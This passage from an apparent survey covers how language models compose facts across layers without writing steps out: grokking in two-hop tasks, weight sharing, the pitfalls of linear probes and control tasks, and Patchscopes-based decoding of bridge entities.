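Wang and colleagues suggest that a model that already fits its training data changes its method because memorising requires more storage. In their main setting, with 7.2 two-hop questions for each practised fact, a model that memorises everything has to store 40,000 facts and about 274,000 separate answers. The two-hop circuit needs at most 80,000 entries, because it stores one copy of the facts in the lower layers for the first hop and another in the upper layers for the second. Training with weight decay, which penalises large weights, should gradually favour the method that stores less. As predicted, grokking came sooner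 with stronger weight decay and with more two-hop questions per fact. With 18 per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more data at the same ratio made no such difference. The number of stored facts is a crude measure of how much a method demands of the model, but it explains much of this pattern.

It also accounts for the failure on isolated facts, since training doesn't reward the model for storing a fact in the upper layers unless a two-hop question uses it there. A second task supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained a model to say which of two entities has the greater value of some attribute, such as age, and it succeeded even with isolated facts. A comparison also needs two facts, but the model can look up both at the same time in the lower layers, so it doesn't need a second copy in the upper layers.

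### Why a known fact fails as the second hop

Wang and colleagues tested isolated facts only paired with each other, which hid a partial success. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of model and split the possible combinations of practised and isolated facts into four test sets. Each set's name has one letter per hop, in order, with I for a practised fact and O for an isolated one.

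| Test set | First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Shared weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test-II | practised | practised | 100% | 100% |
| Test-OI | isolated | practised | over 80% | 97% |
| Test-IO | practised | isolated | almost 0% | 97% |
| Test-OO | isolated | isolated | almost 0% | 84% |

Suppose that "the capital of Texas is Austin" is an isolated fact. The ordinary model can name the capital of Texas when asked directly, and it can name the state Dallas is in, but it can't name the capital of Dallas's state. It usually can if "Dallas is in Texas" is the isolated fact and "the capital of Texas is Austin" is the practised one.

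Zhang and colleagues first checked that the bridge entity wasn't the problem. At layer 5, they replaced the bridge entity's hidden state in a two-hop question with a hidden state for the same entity from an unrelated fact. For instance, they might replace the hidden state for Texas from "Dallas, state" with the one from "Houston, state". If the model has one consistent representation of Texas, the answer should still be Austin. Early in training, the swap usually broke the answer. Swaps from practised facts began to work as Test-II accuracy rose, and swaps from isolated facts began to work later, as Test-OI accuracy rose. Replacing the hidden state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model wasn't ignoring that position.

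The lower layers therefore end up producing a usable representation of Texas whether the fact behind it is practised or isolated, so the fault must lie in how the upper layers use it. When the model learns "(Texas, capital) → Austin" as a single fact, the lower layers already retrieve Austin and the upper layers only have to output it, so the upper layers aren't trained to look up a capital. Two measurements fit this explanation. A linear map from layer 5 to the last layer predicts the final state almost perfectly on single facts, but not on two-hop questions. And when Zhang and colleagues blocked attention to the entity in layers 6 to 8, accuracy on single facts barely fell, whereas blocking attention to the bridge entity in the same layers reduced two-hop accuracy to nearly zero.

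To correct the supposed fault, they then fed the hidden states for isolated facts directly into layer 6 and trained the upper layers to give the right answers, without any new two-hop questions. Accuracy on Test-IO and Test-OO improved substantially after 7,750 steps, whereas 3.5 million steps of ordinary training had produced no improvement. This is strong evidence for the diagnosis, because the model already had everything else the task required.

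To use a fact as the second hop of a new question, the model needed training questions with that same fact second. Ye and colleagues removed certain facts from the second position in the training questions but left them in the first. The model failed on new questions that needed those facts second and did as well as before on the rest. First hops get this practice from the single facts. The hidden state at "state" is identical in "(Dallas, state)" and "(Dallas, state, capital)", because each position in a decoder depends only on the tokens up to that point. Learning the single fact therefore trains the same state that the two-hop question uses. Ye and colleagues say that the model "cheats", since its success with isolated first hops comes from this overlap and not from a general rule for joining facts. This success disappeared when they made isolated facts half of the total.

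### Sharing weights between the two halves

If the trouble is that the upper layers lack their own copy of a fact, one remedy is to let them use the copy in the lower layers. Wang and colleagues had already tried this in an appendix. They gave layers 5 to 8 the same weights as layers 1 to 4, so that the model in effect runs the same four layers twice, and combinations of isolated facts slowly began to work. Zhang and colleagues made it their main remedy, and the last column of the table shows the outcome. (Elsewhere they give about 80% for Test-OI and 60% for Test-OO, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.)

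Sharing weights gives the upper layers access to every fact, but they can look up a fact only if their input is in the right form. The lower layers learned to look up facts from the token "Texas", while in a two-hop question the second pass receives a hidden state instead. Training with shared weights makes the hidden state and the token's representation similar. Zhang and colleagues compared the bridge entity's state at layer 5 with the state that the entity's own token produces at layer 1. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the one with shared weights.

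Access isn't enough without this match. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the two halves separate and trained the upper half on all the single facts, using ordinary token vectors as input. Test-IO rose to nearly 100%, but Test-OO reached only 4%, and Test-OI fell to 6%.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, found limits to weight sharing as a remedy. They took shared-weight models that had learned to combine isolated facts and taught them 2,000 new facts. The models could often use a new fact as the first hop straight away. They failed to use it as the second hop, even though the bridge entity was correct, until they had either trained much longer or seen many more examples. Sharing weights therefore seems to help much more with facts present throughout a long training run than with facts that arrive later. Whether it helps with longer chains is a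 separate question, and *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) tests greater depth separately from unseen combinations.

He and colleagues also showed that grokking and composition don't always occur together. When they included two-hop questions about the isolated facts in the training data, the model formed the same circuit more than three times as fast. When they included only the questions that used those facts in second position, the accuracy curve still looked like grokking, but the model no longer reached the right answers through a bridge entity in the middle layers. A late rise in accuracy on unseen questions is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to compose.

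### What carries over to language models

These experiments show that training can produce composition across layers and that a model can depend on it. But Brinkmann and colleagues say it is unclear whether large language models use similar mechanisms, and Ye and colleagues offer their findings only as preliminary guidance.

Variable routing is the mechanism most likely to transfer to pretrained models. Ordinary text often introduces people and things with attributes that matter a few sentences later, so next-token prediction should reward a general way of linking them. Wu and colleagues cite some direct evidence from earlier work. Some researchers traced variable binding in LLaMA-13B to nine attention heads and one MLP, and others found that all the larger Pythia and LLaMA models they examined share a way of tagging which attribute belongs to which entity. Neither result shows a pretrained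 model following a chain of three assignments, but these models do seem to have the basic operation.

The second-hop failure may partly explain why language models often can't combine two facts they have learned. If it does, a model should do better when its training text used the second fact as part of a longer inference than when the text only stated it. Training text has probably used the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas this way many times, but it may not have done so for the capital of an obscure province. Other explanations predict some of the same failures, however, and experiments that fine-tune large models on invented facts are a more direct test.

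The exact layers and the one-step-per-layer schedules probably don't transfer to language models. A model trained on one task can use every layer for it, but a language model has to fit thousands of tasks into the same layers. Consistent with this, Csordás and colleagues did not find such schedules in pretrained models.

The training conditions differ even more. Zhang and colleagues report that grokking needs more than about 5.4 two-hop examples per fact, while the facts behind 2WikiMultiHopQA, a question set built from Wikipedia, supply about 0.5. To test their method on real facts, they had to choose an unusually dense part of Wikidata, centred on 100 well-connected people. The shared-weight models generalised there, scoring 62% to 66% on Test-OO. Also, no language model is trained on most of its text a thousand times. Size doesn't obviously make up for this, since larger models in Wang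 and colleagues' experiments learned in fewer steps but failed on the same questions.

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on questions with two, three and four hops. The models learned all of them, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. The linear growth fits the earlier point that doubling does little for facts stored in the weights. Training on easier questions first reduced the amount of data needed but didn't remove the problem. If pretraining on text behaves at all similarly, language models should combine two well-known facts in a single forward pass fairly often, but four only rarely.

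## Trained probes: finding intermediate results in hidden states

Researchers who suspect that a model computes an intermediate result without writing it out often start by training a probe to find it. Probes take little compute to train and work on models of any size, but it's easy to conclude too much from their successes.

### How a probing study is built

To get 11 from the prompt "2 + 3 × 3 =" step by step, a model has to compute 9 first. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) looks for such intermediate products with the logit lens. It then uses a linear probe, because a hidden state could encode the 9 even if the logit lens doesn't rank its token highly.

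The probe learns from hidden states saved at one layer and one position, such as the equals sign, each labelled with the product in its expression. The usual classifier is logistic regression, which turns a hidden state $h$ into a probability for each possible product $y$:

$$P(y \mid h) = \text{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Training adjusts only $A$ and $b$, while the model stays frozen. The researcher tests the probe on held-out expressions, then repeats the procedure for every layer. A jump in accuracy at layer 15 suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model computes the product there.

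The same method works for almost any label. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trains probes for the depth of nested brackets, the truth value of a conclusion and the type of arithmetic operation in a step, using 80% of the examples for training and 20% for testing. The choice of split matters a lot because a random one can put nearly identical problems in both sets. Merin therefore held out whole problem templates, so that the probe was tested on unfamiliar kinds of question.

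### A reasoning tree in attention patterns

Probes can also take attention weights as input. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) used such probes to look for a whole reasoning tree, which shows the statements in a correct argument and the order in which they are combined.

Their simplest task was to find the $k$-th smallest of 16 numbers. They fine-tuned a separate GPT-2 model for each $k$ from 1 to 8. In the tree for this task, the $k$ smallest numbers are the leaves and the answer is the root. They also tested LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on ProofWriter and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). In ProofWriter, the model judges whether a conclusion follows from a list of facts and rules. ARC consists of school science questions.

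The probe works in two stages. The first predicts which numbers or statements belong in the tree, and the second predicts the height of each one. Both stages use a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each example the label of the most similar training examples and so has little capacity to learn the task itself. Its input is the attention that the last token (or, for LLaMA, the question) pays to each number or statement, averaged over the heads in each layer. Hou and colleagues scored each stage against the same probe on a randomly initialised model:

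$$\text{score} = \frac{F_{\text{model}} - F_{\text{random}}}{1 - F_{\text{random}}}$$

$F$ is the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, averaged equally over the classes. A score of 0 means that the trained model's attention is no more informative than an untrained model's.

| Model and task | Task accuracy | Stage 1: which items | Stage 2: what height |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, 2nd smallest | 99% | 94 | 98 |
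| Fine-tuned GPT-2, 8th smallest | 91% | 79 | 94 |
| LLaMA, ProofWriter, 4 statements | 95% | 45 | 93 |
| LLaMA, ProofWriter, 24 statements | 86% | 9 | 80 |
| LLaMA, ARC, one-step questions | 56% | 97 | 62 |

Scores are out of 100, and LLaMA's prompt included four worked examples. In GPT-2, the first score was already high in the early layers, while the second stayed low until layer 10 of 12. In LLaMA, the first score levelled off at layer 2 and the second in the middle layers. Hou and colleagues conclude that the models first select the relevant items and then reason with them. Pan and colleagues cite the work as evidence of step-by-step reasoning across layers.

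The GPT-2 result is suggestive, but the second-stage score is weaker evidence than it looks. The answer is one of the numbers in the list, so a model that copies it must attend to that number at some point, however it found it. The LLaMA scores are harder to interpret. With 24 statements, the probe could barely distinguish the relevant ones, yet LLaMA was right 86% of the time. On ARC, the probe identified the relevant statements almost perfectly, but LLaMA got nearly half the questions wrong. Attention favours the relevant statements as early as layer 2, but this might reflect words they share with the question.

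Because a model might encode the tree without using it, Hou and colleagues disabled attention heads in GPT-2. Removing the 10% of heads that focused most sharply on numbers of a particular rank greatly reduced accuracy, while removing the 40% that focused most sharply on particular positions in the list did little harm. GPT-2 therefore depends on heads that respond to rank. But disabling a head removes everything it does, so this doesn't show that the model first finds the $k$ smallest numbers and then chooses among them.

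### Working out which quantities a problem needs

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the Ye and colleagues who studied grokking, ran a more demanding test in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic word problems, in which each quantity depends on others and the sentences come in random order. For example, a problem might say that X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and ask for Y. The training solutions compute X and then Y, without mentioning E.

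A 12-layer model trained on problems with up to 15 operations solved 99% of new 15-operation problems and 78% of 23-operation problems. It almost never computed a quantity it didn't need, even though it wrote no plan first. To leave out E, it has to work out which quantities Y depends on without writing anything down, which takes several steps when the chain of dependencies is long.

The researchers probed for six properties, including whether a quantity is necessary for the answer, whether one quantity depends on another, and whether the model could compute a quantity next. An ordinary probe can't easily test these properties because it has to be told which quantity to test. So the researchers cut the text off at the end of the question and appended the quantity's name between two special tokens. They then trained a linear classifier on the last layer's hidden state at the closing token.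 They kept the language model frozen except for a small trainable adjustment to its input embeddings, which helped it process the unfamiliar format.

The probe predicted necessity correctly 99.8% of the time for 15-operation problems and 94.7% for 23-operation ones, far better than the same probe on an untrained network. For dependencies, always answering "no" would be right 83% of the time, but the probe's accuracy was around 98% or higher both when the true label was "yes" and when it was "no".

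These probes also predicted many of the model's mistakes. On problems with a newly chosen question, the model sometimes computed a quantity it didn't need. Depending on the format and difficulty, the probe had labelled 51% to 84% of those quantities as necessary before the model wrote its first step. A probe that had only learned to solve the problems would be less likely to make the same errors as the model. Still, this probe runs on the model's own layers, so a confusing problem could cause errors in both.

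Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has the full list of necessary quantities before it starts writing. Their design supports a slightly weaker claim, because the probe reads a state that comes after a quantity's name, and the frozen layers can process that name together with the whole problem. The model might therefore work out whether a quantity is necessary only when the probe's prompt mentions it. Even so, these layers can trace a chain of dependencies in one forward pass, which is what latent reasoning requires.

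Evidence about depth also suggests a layer-by-layer search. In a 20-layer model, probes on the shallower layers did best on quantities close to the one in the question, while probes on deeper layers also succeeded with quantities up to eight steps away. This resembles the backward climb Brinkmann and colleagues found in their tree-searching model. A 20-layer model also averaged 94% across the test sets, against 69% for a 4-layer model with about twice as many parameters. But Ye and colleagues didn't alter the hidden states they probed, so the layer-by-layer search is only a plausible interpretation of what they could decode.

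### A probe that does the sum itself

A successful probe may have calculated the intermediate result on its own. Suppose a model sees "3 + 4 + 2 =" and a researcher wants to know whether it computes 3 + 4 on the way to 9. Attention has copied the first two numbers to the last position, where one coordinate of the hidden state holds $a = 3$ and another holds $b = 4$. No layer has added them. A linear probe can still give every candidate sum $s$ the score

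$$\text{score}(s) = s\,a + s\,b - \tfrac{1}{2}s^2$$

For $a = 3$ and $b = 4$, the scores are 24 for $s = 6$, 24.5 for $s = 7$ and 24 for $s = 8$. The true sum always scores highest, because the formula equals $\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b-s)^2$. The probe would therefore be perfectly accurate even on pairs of numbers left out of its training, so a held-out test wouldn't expose the problem.

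Real models don't store numbers this neatly, but the inputs can often be read from the hidden state. In simple additions, Merin could read both operands from the last position with 96% to 100% accuracy. One remedy is to train the same classifier on the input digits alone and count only the accuracy that the hidden state adds, which is none in the example above.

Another way to check whether a probe is doing the arithmetic itself is to change the operation. A probe that adds 3 and 4 itself will also find 7 in "3 − 4 + 2 =", but a model that adds only when told to should represent the sum more strongly when the problem calls for addition. Merin tried this with Qwen2.5-7B at a point just before the model wrote an intermediate result. The test failed because probes could read four arbitrary functions of the two digits there with 99% to 100% accuracy, along with both the sum and the difference.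 Merin then measured how much of the variation in the hidden states each candidate function explained, which identified the operation the model was carrying out.

A probe can also succeed without reading the operands directly, by reading a quantity related to the one it is meant to detect. In 23 × 17 = 391, the product of the last digits is 21, which determines the final 1 of the answer. A probe for that final digit could succeed by reading the 21. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*. At the equals sign, the arithmetic concept was decodable in 89% of the many combinations of model, layer and concept they tested.

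Kumar and colleagues then asked whether the values of a concept formed a definite shape in the hidden states, such as a circle or a helix, and whether that shape belonged to the concept itself. To test the second question, they removed the directions that encoded related concepts and fitted the shapes again. In 81% of the 1,330 cases with a verdict, they classed the shape as inherited from a related concept because the evidence for it did not increase. Only 46 of the 1,330 passed all four of their tests, for decodability, shape, ownership and effect on the output.

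The models may still use the other 1,284. Kumar and colleagues set a strict threshold at every stage, and changing inherited shapes affected the output about as often as changing owned ones. But it is hard to tell which quantity the model is using. For the Dallas question, a probe for the state may be detecting a direction for the region or the time zone, and the model may be using that direction.

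### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks, the random-label tests that measure how much. Each word keeps its label wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising the label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

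Suppose two invented probes read the state from a city's hidden state. The training and test sentences differ but mention the same cities.

| | Probe A | Probe B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on the real states | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy on random labels | 30% | 85% |
| Selectivity | 60 points | 5 points |

Probe B could have reached 90% accuracy by memorising which state each city is in, because it learned random labels nearly as well. Probe A is much worse at memorising, so its 90% is better evidence that the hidden states group cities by state. Testing on cities absent from the training set would also rule out this kind of memorisation, but the random labels would then be useless as a comparison, since no probe could predict them.

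Hewitt and Liang found a real pair of probes much like this one when they tested ELMo, a language model that predates transformers such as BERT, for parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Selectivity was therefore 26 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units lowered the control score to 80.6% with almost no loss on the real task. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

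Accounting for selectivity can also change which layer looks most important. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but they were more selective on the second. The first layer may have the advantage in accuracy because words are easier to identify from it. Claims about the order of steps across a transformer's layers could be wrong for the same reason, since they often rest on small differences in probe accuracy.

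*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success with random labels reflects only the probe and never the hidden states it reads. It also describes a probe that looked poor by the control-task measure but very selective by another. A bigger limitation for research on reasoning is that selectivity measures how much a probe memorises, so it can miss a probe that does the calculation itself. The adding probe from the earlier example has too few parameters to memorise random labels for pairs of numbers, so its control accuracy would be near chance and its selectivity very high, even though the model never added anything.

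### Information the model has but doesn't need

Even if the model itself represents a quantity, it may not need that quantity for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help the models choose between answers. A probe for tense scored 82.8% on one model trained on this data and 82.9% on the same model trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Chance was 50%.

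Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When the researchers used random vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, which was above chance and still about the same whether or not tense varied in the training data. In a separate experiment, they inserted the letter "c", which was irrelevant to the task, at random into half of a set of artificial strings. A probe could detect from the model's hidden state whether a string contained the letter. Smaller hidden states retained less of this kind of information.

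These were small recurrent and bag-of-words models, but large transformers have more room for unneeded information. A language model is trained on a lot of text about Dallas, so a Texas feature may appear whenever the city is mentioned, even in sentences about its airport. If a probe also finds Texas in those sentences, finding it in the Dallas question is much less surprising.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a model uses a property by deleting that property from its hidden states. A researcher trains a linear classifier to predict the property, removes the directions the classifier relied on, and trains another on what remains. The researcher repeats this until no linear classifier can beat always guessing the most common label, then puts the altered states back into the model. If the model uses the property, its output should get worse by more than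 it would if the same number of random directions were removed.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to the final layer of BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. They first used sentences with no words masked, where BERT predicts about 94% of words correctly. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Property | Probe | Commonest label | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
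| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech, broad classes | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

BERT clearly relies on part of speech at this layer. It also encodes where phrases start, but removing that information did no harm. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removing the property. The last row shows why the random control is necessary. Removing grammatical relations did severe damage, but it deleted 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and deleting that many at random was nearly as bad.

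The phrase result covers only one layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may already have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Deleting a property can also remove information correlated with it, so they gave the true labels back to the model and retrained the output layer. Performance recovered for most properties but not fully for grammatical relations. The method removes only what linear classifiers can find, so a property may remain available in some other form.

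To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers sometimes push its hidden state along the probe's direction instead of deleting that direction. This is a poor test because the direction that best detects a concept is often a poor one for changing it, so a push may have no effect only because it was in the wrong direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found different best directions for the two purposes in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Tiwari and colleagues found only about 12% overlap between the features that mattered most to a truthfulness probe and those that most affected the model's answers.

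### When a probe finds nothing

A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because the information may be present in a form the probe can't read. Merin's copied digit was present in the hidden state, although an ordinary probe mostly missed it. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that a linear probe applied at the equals sign in a written calculation was bad at reading the number the model was about to write. Logistic, circular and multi-layer probes did well on the same hidden states in the deeper layers. Logistic probes also draw flat boundaries between classes, so the difference probably comes from the arrangement of numbers each probe is designed to detect. A probe that places numbers in order along a line will miss digits arranged in a circle, where 9 is next to 0.

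The choice of method can also change when a step appears to happen. In *The Shape of Addition*, a 2026 study of Qwen3-4B, trained probes could decode sums and carries from about layer 24 onward, while the logit lens showed little before layer 30. The model may represent the sum for several layers before it favours the matching token. The probes may also be doing part of the addition themselves, in which case the model computes the sum later than layer 24.

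A more powerful probe is less likely to miss an intermediate result in the hidden state but more likely to compute that result itself, and no level of probe complexity avoids both errors. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a hidden state preserves its input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any function of that input.

### Controls in recent studies of reasoning models

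Researchers have known about these problems since about 2020, but recent studies vary in how they handle them. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) probes CODI, a model trained to carry out its chain of thought in hidden states instead of text. In a two-hop task, probes could read the intermediate value throughout this hidden reasoning. The paper takes this as support for sequential computation, in agreement with its logit-lens results. However, the probes' held-out accuracy doesn't rule out the possibility that they computed the intermediate value themselves from the inputs. Another probe read one of the raw inputs almost perfectly at the end of the hidden reasoning, so a comparison with a classifier trained only on the inputs would help test this possibility.

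Other studies include stronger checks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a written chain of thought will produce the right answer when patched into a prompt that asks for it directly. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position in the chain. One control gives every state at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the second control. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) studies how models represent the direction of cause and effect. It uses shuffled labels, keeps each question and its reversed version on the same side of the train-test split, and deletes the directions the probe finds.

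Controls can overturn a result. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe seemed to distinguish types of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Its accuracy dropped to chance once everything predictable from the source dataset, the number of answer options and the response length was removed. *Why2Speak* (2026) shows a milder version of the problem. Its probes identified which of five categories an input belonged to with 51% accuracy before the model started reasoning but only 34% afterwards, because they were reading features of the input that faded as the model worked.

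Reasoning models also encode information they don't fully use. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that a probe could predict from a model's hidden states whether an intermediate answer was correct, yet the models still rechecked answers that were already right. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of using a similar correctness signal to improve answers. None worked consistently, though the tests were small.

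Merin's experiments, the most thorough check so far, suggest that the model doesn't carry an unwritten intermediate result forward as a separate value, even when a probe can read it. The problems required one result to compute another, such as $b = 2 + 3$ followed by $a = 1 + b$. When the model had to give $a$ directly, a standard probe read $b$ at the last prompt token with up to 58% accuracy. Merin then took the hidden states from a problem with a different $b$ and substituted them at every layer, at all five positions between the equation for $b$ and the token before the answer. If the model had computed $b$ and carried it forward, its answer should have changed to match the new $b$. This happened in 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, compared with 88% to 90% when Merin replaced the state at an operand's own token. In 8% of the pairs whose answers differed, the model gave the other problem's final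 answer, so it may sometimes begin to form $a$ early.

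## Decoding the steps of multi-hop questions layer by layer

Researchers can avoid training a probe, which might do the calculation itself, by reading hidden states with the model's own layers. Studies of factual questions like the Dallas one mostly do this, using either the logit lens or a newer method called Patchscopes. This only partly solves the problem, because those layers can also supply facts that a hidden state lacks.

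### Testing each hop on its own

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested the two hops separately in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The tests used 45,595 unfinished sentences such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula.

For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log probability of "Stevie". To check that the name wasn't simply common, they compared this score with the one from a prompt about another song ("Thriller") or another relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). If the model isn't identifying the singer, the original prompt should score higher about half the time. At the best layer, the original prompt scored higher than the one with another song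 in 71%, 72% and 78% of cases, from the smallest model to the largest. It scored higher than the one with another relation in 63%, 64% and 76%.

The second test looked for a link between the bridge entity and the answer. Yang and colleagues compared the model's predictions for the two-hop sentence, $p_2$, with its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", $p_1$. Their consistency score uses the cross-entropy $H$, which is lower when two distributions agree:

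$$C = -\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_2, p_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_1, p_2)$$

They then nudged the hidden state $x$ in the direction that most increases the score for "Stevie", which they called $R$, and checked whether consistency rose:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\, C\big(x + \alpha \nabla R(x)\big)\Big|_{\alpha=0} > 0$$

This test works even if the model is wrong about who the singer's mother is, because it compares the model's outputs only with each other. At the best layer, consistency rose in 64%, 65% and 61% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

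Yang and colleagues therefore call the evidence substantial for the first hop but only moderate for the second, where it also didn't strengthen with model size. In the smallest model, both tests succeeded on up to 46% of the sentences, compared with 25% by chance. But two unrelated tests with success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed about 45% of the time, so this figure is not evidence that the hops tend to succeed together. Results also varied a lot between types of question. In the largest model, both tests succeeded more than 64% of the time for 12 of the 52 types.

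The first-hop result is weaker than it looks for the 7-billion-parameter model because its 71% comes from the last layer, where the state at that token can no longer influence the answer and may only reflect that "Stevie" is a plausible next word. The second test counts a tiny rise in consistency the same as a large one. But both tests were run on one layer at a time and could miss a route spread over several, so Yang and colleagues suggest their figures may be a lower bound.

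### Reading a hidden state by moving it to another prompt

The logit lens works badly in early layers, where a model would need to complete the first hop to leave enough layers for the second. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu et al., 2024) introduced a method that works better there. A researcher runs the model on the question and saves one hidden state, then runs the model on a second prompt that lists a few subjects with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder, "x". The researcher replaces the hidden state at "x" with the saved one and lets the model continue writing. If the model then describes John Lennon, the saved state held enough information for the model to arrive at Lennon.

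They illustrated this with the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales" in the 13-billion-parameter model Vicuna. The state at "Wales" produced a description of a country in layers 1 to 3, of a royal title in layers 4 and 5, and of Diana herself in layer 6. A probe could show this only if the researcher had included each of those labels.

The drawback, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge, is that the model keeps computing after the researcher inserts the state, so it can add information the state didn't contain. Suppose the state at "Dallas" encodes only the city. When asked to describe it, the model may still write that Dallas is a city in Texas, and a researcher searching the output for "Texas" would count this as a successful decoding.

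*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested Patchscopes on six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency. Patchscopes recovered the right answer from Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states 38% of the time, on average. The same model was right 64% of the time when it saw only the original text and the question. For Ministral 8B, the figures were 27% and 68%. A correct description of a hidden state can therefore come from the input text and the decoding model's own knowledge.

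The decoding prompt can also favour some answers regardless of which state the researcher inserts. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) corrects for this by running the prompt without an inserted state and measuring how much each word's probability changes. Studies that only record whether a name appears in the output lack this baseline. The paper also warns that early-layer output mostly reflects the current token.

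### Where the bridge entity appears

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used Patchscopes to follow both hops in six models. In one question, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To limit the co-occurrence shortcuts that *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) describes, Biran and colleagues removed any question that the model could still answer when the song or the relation was missing. For example, they dropped this question if the model completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with Yoko Ono.

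They looked at the last token of the first hop ("Imagine") and the last token of the prompt ("is"). For questions that the models answered correctly, the table gives the share for which Patchscopes found the entity and the average layer where it first did so.

| Model | Bridge entity at "Imagine" | Bridge entity at "is" | Answer at "is" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40 layers) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 34%, layer 18.2 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
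| LLaMA 3 8B (32 layers) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80 layers) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32 layers) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 75%, layer 11.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |

In every model, the bridge entity appeared at "Imagine" before the answer appeared at "is". Biran and colleagues conclude that early layers complete the first hop, middle layers carry the result to the end of the prompt, and later layers complete the second hop. To check the middle stage, they blocked attention from the last token to "Imagine" in seven consecutive layers at a time and recorded whether the answer changed. They also used two decoding methods to look for the bridge entity at the last token. At least one of these three checks detected a transfer in 78% to 97% of the correctly answered questions.

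This is evidence that information flows from the first position to the second, but it doesn't show which information, because blocking attention removes everything the last token would have received from "Imagine", including the song's title. The decoding results at the last token don't fit a simple sequence either, since in three of the six models the bridge entity appeared there later on average than the answer. The model may carry out the second hop using something other than a readable copy of "John Lennon". Merin's experiments with capitals also suggest this, because the country was easy to read at the last token but mattered only at the city's token.

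Finding the bridge entity also does little to predict whether the model will answer correctly. When a model answered both single-hop questions correctly but got the combined question wrong, Patchscopes still found the bridge entity at the "Imagine" position in 41% to 78% of cases. On average, it appeared in later layers than it did for correct answers in four of the six models, and in slightly earlier layers in the other two.

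### Sending a late state back to an early layer

If a model completes the first hop too late, the remaining layers may not store the fact it needs for the second. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They saved a hidden state from a late layer, reran the same prompt, and put the state into an earlier layer at the same token position, so that the early layers could use a result that normally appears only after them.

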